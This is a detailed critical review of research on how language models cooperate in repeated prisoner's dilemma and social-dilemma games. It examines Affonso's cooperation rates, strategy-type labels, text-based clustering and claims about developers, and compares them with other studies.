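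Self-play therefore tends to overstate how much a reciprocating model cooperates in a mixed field. Affonso finds the same tendency among his 16 models, most of which cooperate with themselves about as much as with others, or more.

The perfect scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the options from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation in self-play fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. Llama-3-8B, which had been the least cooperative model, became the most cooperative at 72%. Affonso labels the options with neutral letters, which avoids this particular problem.

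The small matrix is nearly symmetric because the two players in every pairing end up doing the same thing. A matrix becomes asymmetric when one player keeps cooperating with an opponent that defects. How often this happens depends on a model's forgiveness rate, which is how often it cooperates in the round after its opponent defects. Its reciprocation rate is how often it cooperates in the round after its opponent cooperates.

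Affonso reports both rates for every model, pooled over all opponents, and they give a rough idea of what individual cells should contain. GPT-4o Mini has a forgiveness rate of 18.3%, and GPT-5 Nano cooperates only 1 or 2% of the time, whatever its opponent did. When the two play each other, GPT-4o Mini should therefore cooperate in about 19% of rounds after the first, and GPT-5 Nano in about 1%. Gemini 3 Flash has a forgiveness rate of 0.3%, so both cells for its match with GPT-5 Nano should be close to 1%.

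Gemini 3 Flash is one of the most cooperative of the 16 models overall, so its cell against GPT-5 Nano is very misleading on its own. A low figure may be due to either the row model or its column opponent, and readers can't tell which from a single cell.

### The cooperation rates

The next table gives the average cooperation rate of each of the 25 models, in per cent, with separate columns for the models that played each other and those that played only fixed strategies.

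| Developer | Played other models and fixed strategies | Played only fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3 | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-5.3: 23.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5; 2.0 Flash: 8.3 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |
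| DeepSeek | R1: 36.6; V3: 31.0 | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 | – |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5 | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4 | – |

These rates pool ten games, although one of Affonso's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Three are public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally among the diners, and a bar worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. The bar game has no obvious cooperative choice.

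Affonso summarises the range of cooperation rates as a 48-fold difference (71.5% divided by 1.5%). This ratio is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. His 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 Nano is 1.0 to 1.9%, which gives ratios from about 72 down to about 38. In the same data, GPT-5 Nano is only 3.5 times as likely to defect as Claude Opus 4.6 (98.5% against 28.5%). The difference of 70 percentage points is a better summary because it is the same for cooperation and defection.

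Another of the paper's ratios is wrong. Affonso warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The defection rate rises from 49.7% to 93.7% between these models, which is slightly less than double. The 33 appears to come from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a different model.

The paper's broader claim, that models differ more in cooperation than in other kinds of strategic behaviour, does not depend on these ratios. In games where both players gain by matching their choices, for example, the models' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

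### The gap between small and large Claude models

Anthropic's two small models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four large ones about 70%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the small models played in the round-robin, while the large ones faced only fixed strategies, so the difference could be due to the type of opponent rather than model size.

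The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Anthropic's average of 55.2% is well above Google's 32.2% and OpenAI's 28.3%, but four of Anthropic's six models played only against fixed strategies, compared with two of Google's six and three of OpenAI's eight. Among the 16 models in the round-robin, the two Claude models rank fourth and fifth, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

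A model's cooperation rate can depend a lot on its opponent. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng et al., 2026), three recent models played 20-round matches against two kinds of scripted opponent. Generous opponents rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection. Extortionate opponents cooperated just enough to encourage cooperation, while ensuring they never earned less than the model. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with the generous opponents and 17.7% with the extortionate ones.

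Affonso's response rates allow a rough correction for this. He reports how many of each model's rounds followed cooperation by the opponent and how many followed defection. If s is the share that followed cooperation, then:

cooperation after the first round = s × reciprocation rate + (1 − s) × forgiveness rate

The value of s was 72% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Putting both models' response rates into the formula with the same s shows how they would compare if their opponents had cooperated equally often.

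| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cooperation rate | 71.5% | 39.8% | 32 |
| Reciprocation rate | 92.8% | 68.5% | 24 |
| Forgiveness rate | 4.5% | 5.1% | −1 |
| Estimated rate if s = 72% | 68% | 51% | 17 |
| Estimated rate if s = 50% | 49% | 37% | 12 |

When the opponents' behaviour is held equal, the gap shrinks from 32 points to 17, or to 12 if both models face the less cooperative mix. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the reciprocation rates. Haiku 4.5 is more likely to defect on an opponent that has just cooperated.

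The formula leaves out the first round, when there is no earlier move to respond to. Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every match. Haiku 4.5's overall average implies a first-round rate of about 66%. Including first rounds raises the estimates at s = 72% to about 72% for Opus 4.6 and 53% for Haiku 4.5, a gap of 19 points.

A more serious limitation is that opponents react to what a model does. A model that defects in the first round against tit-for-tat will face a defection in the second, but the formula treats that defection as part of the environment.

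Among the large models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 each played 90 matches against fixed strategies in the cooperation games. Opponents had cooperated before 73% of Sonnet 4.6's later choices, but only 53% of GPT-5.3's. Both models were meant to face the same strategies, so most of that difference probably comes from how they played.

The opponents of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed by about as much in how often they cooperated, so Haiku 4.5 may have caused much of that difference too. If so, the correction removes too much, and the gap against identical opponents would be between 19 and 32 points. That range assumes that a model's response rates stay the same against new opponents, but GPT-4o mini's rates changed in the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros.

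Haiku 4.5 also played the fixed strategies, so comparing its results in those matches directly with those of Opus 4.6 would avoid most of these problems. Affonso charts how all 25 models played against each of the 13 strategies in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but his headline rates combine results against all opponents.

The correction barely changes the comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. With s = 72%, GPT-5 Nano would still cooperate in only about 2% of rounds, because it defects whatever its opponent does.

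### Missing matches and uneven counts

Affonso planned 54,560 matches for the 16 models across all the games, including matches against fixed strategies. He describes the round-robin as complete, but the counts he lists for each model add up to 47,969, which is 12% fewer. Unparseable replies cannot explain the gap, since he puts their rate below 1%.

The large models have 3,937 matches instead of the planned 3,300 or so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 521 and Gemini 3 Pro has 304, although every model was supposed to play the same set. A model's average would shift if its missing matches were mostly against harsh strategies or mostly against lenient ones.

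The counts for the 16 models also suggest that their averages cover different opponents. The counts for all 25 models add up to 51,906, the total number of matches, so the list must credit each match between two models to only one of them.

If the program credits each match to whichever model comes first in a fixed order, the top model gets credit for its matches against all 15 others, and the bottom model only for its self-play and its matches against fixed strategies. Each step down the order should then lower the count by 190 (38 games times five matches). The actual counts fall from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, an average of 200 per step.

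The cooperation rates seem to follow the same rule, since they are based on 616 matches for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 262 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. If so, Qwen's average of 49.4% leaves out its matches against nearly all the other models, and its third place among the 16 means little. Comparisons between models from the same developer are less affected, because those models are next to each other in this order and their averages cover nearly the same opponents.

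### Changes across generations

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation among Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The models behind both trends all played in the round-robin, so the change of design cannot explain them. The table below adds the correction for opponents, using the same 72% as before.

| Model | Reported rate | Share of rounds after opponent cooperated | Estimated rate if that share is 72% |
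|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 32% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 32% | 27% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 31% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 27% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 39% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 62% | 61% |

Both trends survive the correction. However, Mini and Nano are two sizes of the same generation, so the fall from 50.3% to 1.5% spans a change in size as well as generation. Within each size, the Mini models fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%, and the Nano models fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. These are still large declines, but they cover only three generations of Mini and two of Nano. Google's models also cover three generations rather than four, because Affonso counts Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, with and without thinking.

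Neither trend clearly extends to the larger models. Among those that played only fixed strategies, OpenAI's rates fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Affonso describes GPT-5.4 as a partial recovery from the low rates of GPT-5 Mini and Nano, but that comparison again mixes the two designs. The rates for Google's large models fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

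Anthropic's lead among the large models is more secure. All nine large models were meant to face the same fixed strategies, and the four Claude models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was next, 13 percentage points below the lowest Claude model. The individual rates are imprecise because there was one match per combination and between 56 and 90 cooperation matches per model, but all four Claude models cooperated more than any other large model.

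De Melo and colleagues tested two generations of models from each of the three developers against the same scripted opponents, which provides an outside check on the trends. The opponents varied in reputation, strategy and the facial expressions they showed after each round.

OpenAI's cooperation rate rose in this experiment, from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's barely changed, from 56.8% for Claude 3.5 to 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Affonso's downward trend came from smaller OpenAI models, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that the decline is specific to OpenAI's small models.

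Google's results are harder to reconcile with Affonso's. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's study, but here it ranked between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so its rate was between 42.9% and 56.8%. Gemini 3 cooperated 52.3% of the time. Any rise from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 was therefore at most about 9 points, compared with 48 in Affonso's study.

Half of the scripted opponents were generous, and the prompts told a story about choosing between a green and a blue project. Either could have made Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperate more than it did when given only a list of payoffs. De Melo and colleagues also tested the two generations slightly differently. They asked the newer models to explain every choice, which can itself change how a model plays, and ran 10 matches per condition with them instead of 39.

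## Sorting models into strategy types and clusters

Models can reach the same average cooperation rate through different strategies. Tit-for-tat and a player who tosses a coin may both cooperate in half their rounds, but only tit-for-tat's choices depend on the opponent. Affonso therefore sorts his 25 models in three further ways: by their response to the opponent's last move, by the change in their cooperation over ten rounds, and by the words they use to explain their choices.

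The broad divisions between models are reliable. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its opponent does, while the large Claude models usually return cooperation. Several models stop cooperating in the last round, while others keep cooperating. The finer labels often depend on a few choices. Affonso's figures also make his claim that a model's developer is the best predictor of its cooperation look stronger than it is.

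### Types based on the opponent's last move

Affonso defines six types by setting thresholds on the reciprocation rate, P(C|C), and the forgiveness rate, P(C|D). Both rates pool all ten cooperation games and all opponents. The last column lists each model's reciprocation rate, then its forgiveness rate.

| Type | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate | Models (both rates in per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
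| Strict reciprocator | Above 60% | Below 10% | Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8, 4.5), Sonnet 4.6 (91.7, 4.1), Opus 4.5 (90.4, 4.1), Sonnet 4.5 (88.7, 8.8) and six others |
| Grudge-holder | Above 60% | Below 3% | Gemini 3 Flash (83.6, 0.3), Gemini 3 Pro (77.5, 2.8), Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8, 0.4) |
| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40%, but fails the strict test | Below the reciprocation rate | GPT-4o Mini (67.2, 18.3), DeepSeek V3 (54.8, 8.8) and four others |
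| Weak reciprocator | 20 to 40% | Below the reciprocation rate | GPT-4.1 Nano (35.0, 5.9), GPT-5.3 (34.0, 1.8) |
| Unconditional defector | Below 20% | Below 10% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (12.5, 6.1), GPT-5 Mini (10.5, 2.8), GPT-5 Nano (2.1, 1.0) |
| Anti-reciprocator | Below the forgiveness rate | Above the reciprocation rate | Llama 3.3 70B (14.3, 22.2) |

The thresholds on the reciprocation rate fall in gaps between the models' rates. No model has a rate between 14.3 and 34.0%, between 35.0 and 48.3%, or between 54.8 and 62.8%. The 3% threshold for forgiveness has no such gap. Among the models that reciprocate more than 60% of the time, the forgiveness rates nearest the threshold are 1.5, 2.8, 3.7 and 4.1%.

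GPT-4.1 is a grudge-holder by Affonso's own rule, since it reciprocates 72.2% of the time and forgives 1.5%, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator. The mistake matters because he presents grudge-holding as a trait of the newest Gemini models and links it to their behaviour in the last round. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, and it also stops cooperating in the last round.

The large models' forgiveness rates are based on small counts. The next table reconstructs the counts from the published percentages and adds 95% Wilson intervals, which give a range of plausible values for a proportion and work reasonably well when the count is close to zero.

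| Model | Times it forgave | Forgiveness rate | 95% interval | Listed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 6 of 1,875 | 0.3% | 0.1 to 0.7% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 243 | 0.4% | 0.1 to 2.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 of 195 | 1.5% | 0.5 to 4.4% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 of 181 | 2.8% | 1.2 to 6.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 179 | 4.5% | 2.3 to 8.6% | Strict reciprocator |

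Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have different labels, but the intervals for both models' forgiveness rates include the 3% cutoff. If Gemini 3 Pro had forgiven one more defection, its rate would have been 3.3% and it would have been labeled a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly below the forgiveness cutoff, but the interval for its reciprocation rate runs from 57 to 68%, so it might not reciprocate often enough to qualify as a grudge-holder. Of the three listed grudge-holders, only Gemini 3 Flash clearly belongs in that category. These intervals are also too narrow because they were calculated as if rounds from the same match were independent.

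"Unconditional defector" is also too strong a label for two of the three models given it. GPT-5 Mini cooperates almost four times as often after its opponent cooperates as after its opponent defects, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperates twice as often. Each condition has more than a thousand rounds, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these differences. Only GPT-5 Nano's choices depend little on what its opponent did.

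### What two numbers cannot separate

Affonso compares strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat has a reciprocation rate of 100% and a forgiveness rate of 0%, so it would count as a grudge-holder under his thresholds.

Grim trigger's reciprocation rate depends on the opponent, because once it starts to punish, it keeps defecting even if the opponent cooperates again. In ten-round matches against a player that chooses at random, it would cooperate after about 22% of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the thresholds would class it as a weak reciprocator.

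Only tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated, but a pair of rates based on the opponent's move alone can't show this. Such a pair describes a reactive strategy, not a memory-one strategy, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma*. The "fingerprints" from the seven tournaments with changing populations give all four memory-one responses, so they are better for distinguishing a grudge from ordinary retaliation.

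### The anti-reciprocator

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 14.3% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 22.2% after its opponent defected. Affonso concludes that an opponent could exploit the model by defecting. With 1,157 rounds of one kind and 1,957 of the other, the difference is too large to be sampling error if rounds are independent.

Pooling can produce this pattern in a model that reciprocates in every game it plays. Suppose that a model plays two games, with these results:

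| | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Game B | 70 of 200 (35%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both games | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

In each game, the invented model cooperates more often after its opponent cooperates than after its opponent defects, but in the pooled figures it cooperates less often. This is because most of its opponents' cooperation occurred in game A, where the model rarely cooperates. The same reversal can happen if A and B are two kinds of opponent in a single game.

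This version probably does not explain Llama's result. If the invented model played ten-round matches, the standard deviation of its cooperation rate across matches would be about 15 percentage points. Llama's was only 9.9 points, less than the 12.6 expected from a player that cooperates at random 20% of the time. Its overall rate therefore seems to have differed little between games or opponents.

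Pooling over rounds may still explain this pattern. If Llama tended to cooperate late in a match, after its early defections had provoked opponents into defecting, much of its cooperation would follow defection, whatever its reason for cooperating. Comparing its responses within the same game, against the same opponent and in the same round would show whether pooling is responsible. Until someone makes that comparison, it is premature to advise anyone to defect against this model, and other studies of it conflict.

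### Cooperation over ten rounds

Affonso's second grouping uses the cooperation rate in each round. The players know that round ten is the last, so backward induction predicts defection there. He defines three types:

- A terminal cooperator cooperates more than 50% of the time in round ten.
- A strategic exploiter cooperates more than 50% of the time in round nine and less than 10% in round ten.
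- An unconditional defector stays below 20% in every round.

He publishes round-by-round figures for nine models. Applying his thresholds to them gives the last column.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | Terminal cooperator |
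| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | Strategic exploiter |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | Unconditional defector |

Three of the nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, fit none of the types. The 57% final-round cooperation rate that Affonso attributes to Anthropic's four frontier models therefore covers only three of them.

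The fixed thresholds cause part of the problem, because the level of cooperation in round nine also depends on the opponents. The large models' opponents included some that always defect, and few models keep cooperating with them. The share of round-nine cooperation that disappears in round ten is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose all of it, and GPT-4.1 loses 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses about half, Opus 4.5 loses 13%, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 lose none. On this measure, the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 clearly belong together.

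The sudden drop is one of the study's firmest results. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 matches in round nine and in none of them in round ten. (One of Affonso's notes gives only 7 to 20 matches per model for this analysis, but the published percentages fit the larger counts.)

The drop also lowers the model's reciprocation rate. A model has nine chances to respond in each match, and Gemini 3 Pro always defects on the last one. If its opponents' cooperation was spread evenly over the match, its reciprocation rate in the earlier rounds was about 87%, compared with 77.5% overall. Some of the apparent difference in reciprocity between Gemini and Claude therefore comes from how they treat the final round.

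Affonso interprets Claude's final-round cooperation as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, since its written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. But tit-for-tat would also cooperate with a cooperative opponent in the last round, because it ignores the round number. Affonso accepts that the models may not apply backward induction here, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

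His explanation of Gemini's behaviour has a similar gap. He relates it to a theory by Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player cooperates for most of a finite match to build a reputation, then exploits it at the end. The rule "play tit-for-tat, but defect in round ten" would produce the same behaviour. Affonso adds that the Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation until round nine and about defecting in round ten, but a model following the simple rule could write that too.

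The types differ in practice whatever the models' motives. If Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds under the standard payoffs and then played round ten in their usual ways, Gemini would win 32 points to 27. This is a prediction, since the two never played each other in this study.

### Grouping models by what they write

The third grouping is based on the short texts that the models wrote in each round of all 38 games, rather than on their choices. Affonso uses it to see whether models from the same developer write alike. He follows Hodoscope, a six-step method that other researchers developed to look for unusual behaviour in AI agents.

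1. Collect the texts. Affonso drops any shorter than 30 characters, which leaves 545,691, and draws 41,520 of them. He takes equal numbers from 34 players: the 25 models and nine fixed strategies. Fixed strategies don't write anything, so his program generates sentences for them, such as "I will cooperate".
2. Give every word in a text a weight. The weight rises with the number of times the word occurs in that text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. A common formula is (1 + ln f) × ln(N/n), where f is the word's count in the text, N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. If "option" occurred in 40,000 of the 41,520 texts and "fairness" in 400, one use of "fairness" would weigh more than 100 times as much as one use of "option". With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, each text becomes a list of 5,000 numbers.
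3. Reduce each list to 384 numbers. A technique called singular value decomposition finds combinations of words whose weights tend to vary together and keeps the 384 that preserve the most information.
4. Average the lists for each player. The result is one point per player in a space of 384 dimensions.
5. Build a tree. The program measures the angle between every two points, joins the two closest players, and then keeps joining the closest groups. It defines the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members, which is known as average linkage.
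6. Compute a silhouette score for each model, using the developers as the groups.

The top branch of the tree separates the language models from the fixed strategies, which is unsurprising because a program wrote the fixed strategies' sentences. Below that, the Claude models form a tight group, while OpenAI's models are scattered. For example, GPT-4o Mini is closer to some Google and DeepSeek models than to GPT-5 Nano.

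Affonso's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a model's average distance to the other models from its own developer and b is its average distance to all models from other developers. A score near 1 means that the model is much closer to its own family than to the rest, and a negative score means that it is closer to the rest. The average over all developers is 0.001 because high and low scores cancel. Anthropic's models average 0.48, with a range of 0.20 to 0.62, and OpenAI's models average −0.60.

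The standard silhouette defines b as the smallest of the average distances to each other group. Suppose a model's average distance is 0.30 to its own family and 0.25, 0.60 and 0.65 to three other developers' families, which are equal in size. Affonso's formula averages the last three distances to 0.50 and gives a score of 0.40. The standard formula uses 0.25 and gives −0.17, because one other family is closer than the model's own. The standard score can never be higher than Affonso's, so Anthropic's 0.48 might fall under the standard formula. By a common rule of thumb, an average score above 0.5 shows reasonable grouping and one between 0.25 and 0.5 shows weak grouping.

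OpenAI's average score of −0.60 looks wrong under either definition. It would mean that OpenAI's models are, on average, about 2.5 times as far from one another as from everyone else's. With eight OpenAI models and this measure of distance, that ratio cannot exceed 16/7, or about 2.3, and it reaches that limit only if all the other models are at a single point in the middle of OpenAI's. The published score may come from a different calculation than the one Affonso describes.

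A larger difficulty is that the method measures vocabulary. Models from one company may share habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with strategy, and they might form the same groups when writing about an unrelated task. Affonso acknowledges that word weights can miss deeper meaning, but still calls the result a behavioural signature. Wording and behaviour should be kept apart, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 belong to the tightest group in his text analysis even though their cooperation rates differ by 32 percentage points. Running the same analysis on texts about an unrelated task would show how much of the grouping comes from shared phrasing.

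### How much depends on the developer

Affonso calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation and writes that it explains more of the variance than size, reasoning ability or generation. He supports this with a table of averages and ranges for each developer. He ran no formal test of differences between developers because he had too few models from each. The table gives averages of 55.2% for Anthropic, 32.2% for Google and 28.3% for OpenAI, but the individual rates he lists average 60.2%, 35.3% and 29.6%.

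The 25 published cooperation rates allow a rough test of whether models from the same developer cooperate at similar rates. Grouping the models by developer accounts for 40% of the variance, but randomly assigning them to seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. This is partly because Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have one model each, and a group of one always matches its own average exactly. A standard F-test, which approximates the result of shuffling the developers' names many times, gives a probability of about 12% that random groups would account for at least as much variance as the real ones.

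Sorting the same models into two groups, the nine large ones and the other sixteen, accounts for 36% of the variance, compared with 4% for random labels. Size may not be the cause, since the two groups also faced different opponents, but the figures don't support the claim that the developer matters more than size.

The case for Anthropic alone is stronger. Its four large models were the most cooperative of the nine. If the developers' names were shuffled at random among the nine models, this would happen once in 126 times. However, the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because three OpenAI models or two Google models at the top would have attracted the same attention. The chance that any one of the three developers would take all the top places is 1 in 21.

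Shuffling also treats each model as independent evidence, but these models are closely related. All of Anthropic's models in the study are versions 4.5 or 4.6, and two of the six are the same model with and without thinking. OpenAI's range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4, and Google's from Gemini 2.0 to 3.1. Anthropic's models may therefore play and write alike because the company released them close together. A fairer comparison would use models of similar generations from each developer or include older Claude models.

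This also weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's consistency comes from constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. He notes that he cannot identify the cause from his data. Because only one company represents the method, any other difference between Anthropic and its competitors would explain the result equally well.

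### Better ways of finding types

Economists' methods for identifying the strategies people use in this game also apply to language models. In *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heller and Tubul (2023) analysed about 145,800 choices by 1,734 people from 12 earlier papers. They described each person by the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy, then used the k-means algorithm to group people with similar probabilities.

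K-means starts with a chosen number of group centres, k. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Heller and Tubul ran this from 300 random starting points and chose five groups, because adding more improved the fit only slightly. About 30% of people almost always defected. Another 25% played roughly like tit-for-tat, 20% like tit-for-tat with an opening defection, and 20% like grim trigger. The remaining 5% almost always cooperated.

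They then checked whether the groups depended on their analysis choices. Four of the five groups stayed nearly the same for every k from four to seven, and the results were similar when they left out up to half of the early matches. They also measured how well the groups predicted behaviour, on a scale from 0% for a coin toss to 100% for the best possible prediction from each person's own five probabilities. Their five groups reached 85%, compared with 78% for the five matching textbook strategies with an allowance for random mistakes.

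Even so, researchers disagree about the types in these data. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the people who do not simply defect follow four distinct strategies. Backhaus and Breitmoser concluded that they all follow a single strategy, which cooperates about 35% of the time after a round in which only one player defected. Data from 1,734 people did not resolve that disagreement, so data from 25 language models will not firmly establish six types.

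Dal Bó and Fréchette's method, strategy-frequency estimation, assumes that each player follows one strategy from a list of candidates but makes the opposite move with a small probability γ. A strategy that predicts m of a player's n moves correctly then has a likelihood of (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m). If γ is 0.1 and tit-for-tat predicts nine of ten moves correctly while grim trigger predicts seven, the ten moves are 81 times as likely under tit-for-tat. The method estimates γ and the share of players following each strategy by finding the values that make all the observed choices most likely.

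*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) was an early use of the method on language models. It gives each strategy a score between 0 and 1 for how well the strategy matches a model's play. The scores measure resemblance and need not add up to 1, so they are not shares.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applied the usual version to GPT-5.2 in repeated matches against people. When the players could not talk, the estimated share of tit-for-tat in GPT-5.2's play was 90%. When they could chat before each match, it fell to 47%, and grim trigger rose from 8% to 43%. Anwar and Georgalos do not think the model changed its strategy. It opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of matches in every condition, but people defected far less after chatting, so there were fewer occasions to observe how it responded to defection.

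Cooperative strategies play identically until someone defects, so only rounds after a defection can be used to tell them apart. Such rounds made up 46.5% of the total without chat and about 16% with chat. The same problem affects any tournament in which the models mostly cooperate, and a longer list of candidate strategies makes it worse.

A third approach is to train a classifier to recognise strategies from examples. *More at Stake* (2026) uses such classifiers to study whether five models change their strategies when the prompt is in another language or when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number. Multiplying the payoffs leaves the best choices unchanged, so any shift must come from how the model processes the prompt. The classifiers learned to recognise always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Such a classifier needs a "none of these" option, or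 it will assign one of the strategies it was trained on to a model that plays something else.

Researchers can test the types from any sorting method by resampling. They draw matches at random from the data, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, then recalculate the rates and sort the models again. A model's type is stable if the model gets the same label nearly every time they do this. They need to draw whole matches rather than single rounds, because one early defection can affect every later round.

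The published counts allow a rough version of this test if one treats rounds as independent. Gemini 3 Pro would lose its grudge-holder label in nearly four out of ten resamples, and Claude Opus 4.6 would gain it in about one in five. GPT-4.1, which Affonso does not list as a grudge-holder, would meet the forgiveness threshold for that label in more than nine out of ten. Resampling whole matches would probably make the labels even less stable.

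Resampling cannot show how a model would respond to a situation it never encountered. About a third of the people in Heller and Tubul's data never experienced at least one of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, and Heller and Tubul filled the gaps with each person's average cooperation rate. The gaps can be wider for language models. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only about 54 of 3,402 non-final rounds, so there is little evidence of what it does after mutual cooperation. To find out, a researcher has to write that history into a prompt or ask the model for its whole strategy.

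## Asking five models for their strategies instead of watching them play

A tournament shows how a model responds to defection only if a player defects. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with strategy elicitation. They described a situation in the game to a model, asked for its next move, and repeated this for every situation a memory-one strategy has to cover. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded.

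The five models gave very different answers about what they would do after a defection. When they played each other, their play looked almost identical because there were almost no defections. Asking models for their strategies therefore finds differences that a cooperation matrix can miss. But the answers changed when the prompt included one more sentence or one more round of history, so it is risky to treat them as a model's fixed strategy.

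### The five questions and the answers

Each prompt describes an interaction of "several rounds" with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and two options labelled L and R. It does not mention cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the model chooses a move for the first round. The other four each give a different outcome of the previous round, such as "you chose L, the other agent chose R", and the model chooses its next move. In every version, the model must reply with a single letter and no explanation.

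Pal and colleagues asked each question 50 times. The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate. The column headings list the model's own move first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
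| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver is tit-for-tat except that it also cooperates after mutual defection. The name comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), a study of players that take turns and sometimes make mistakes.

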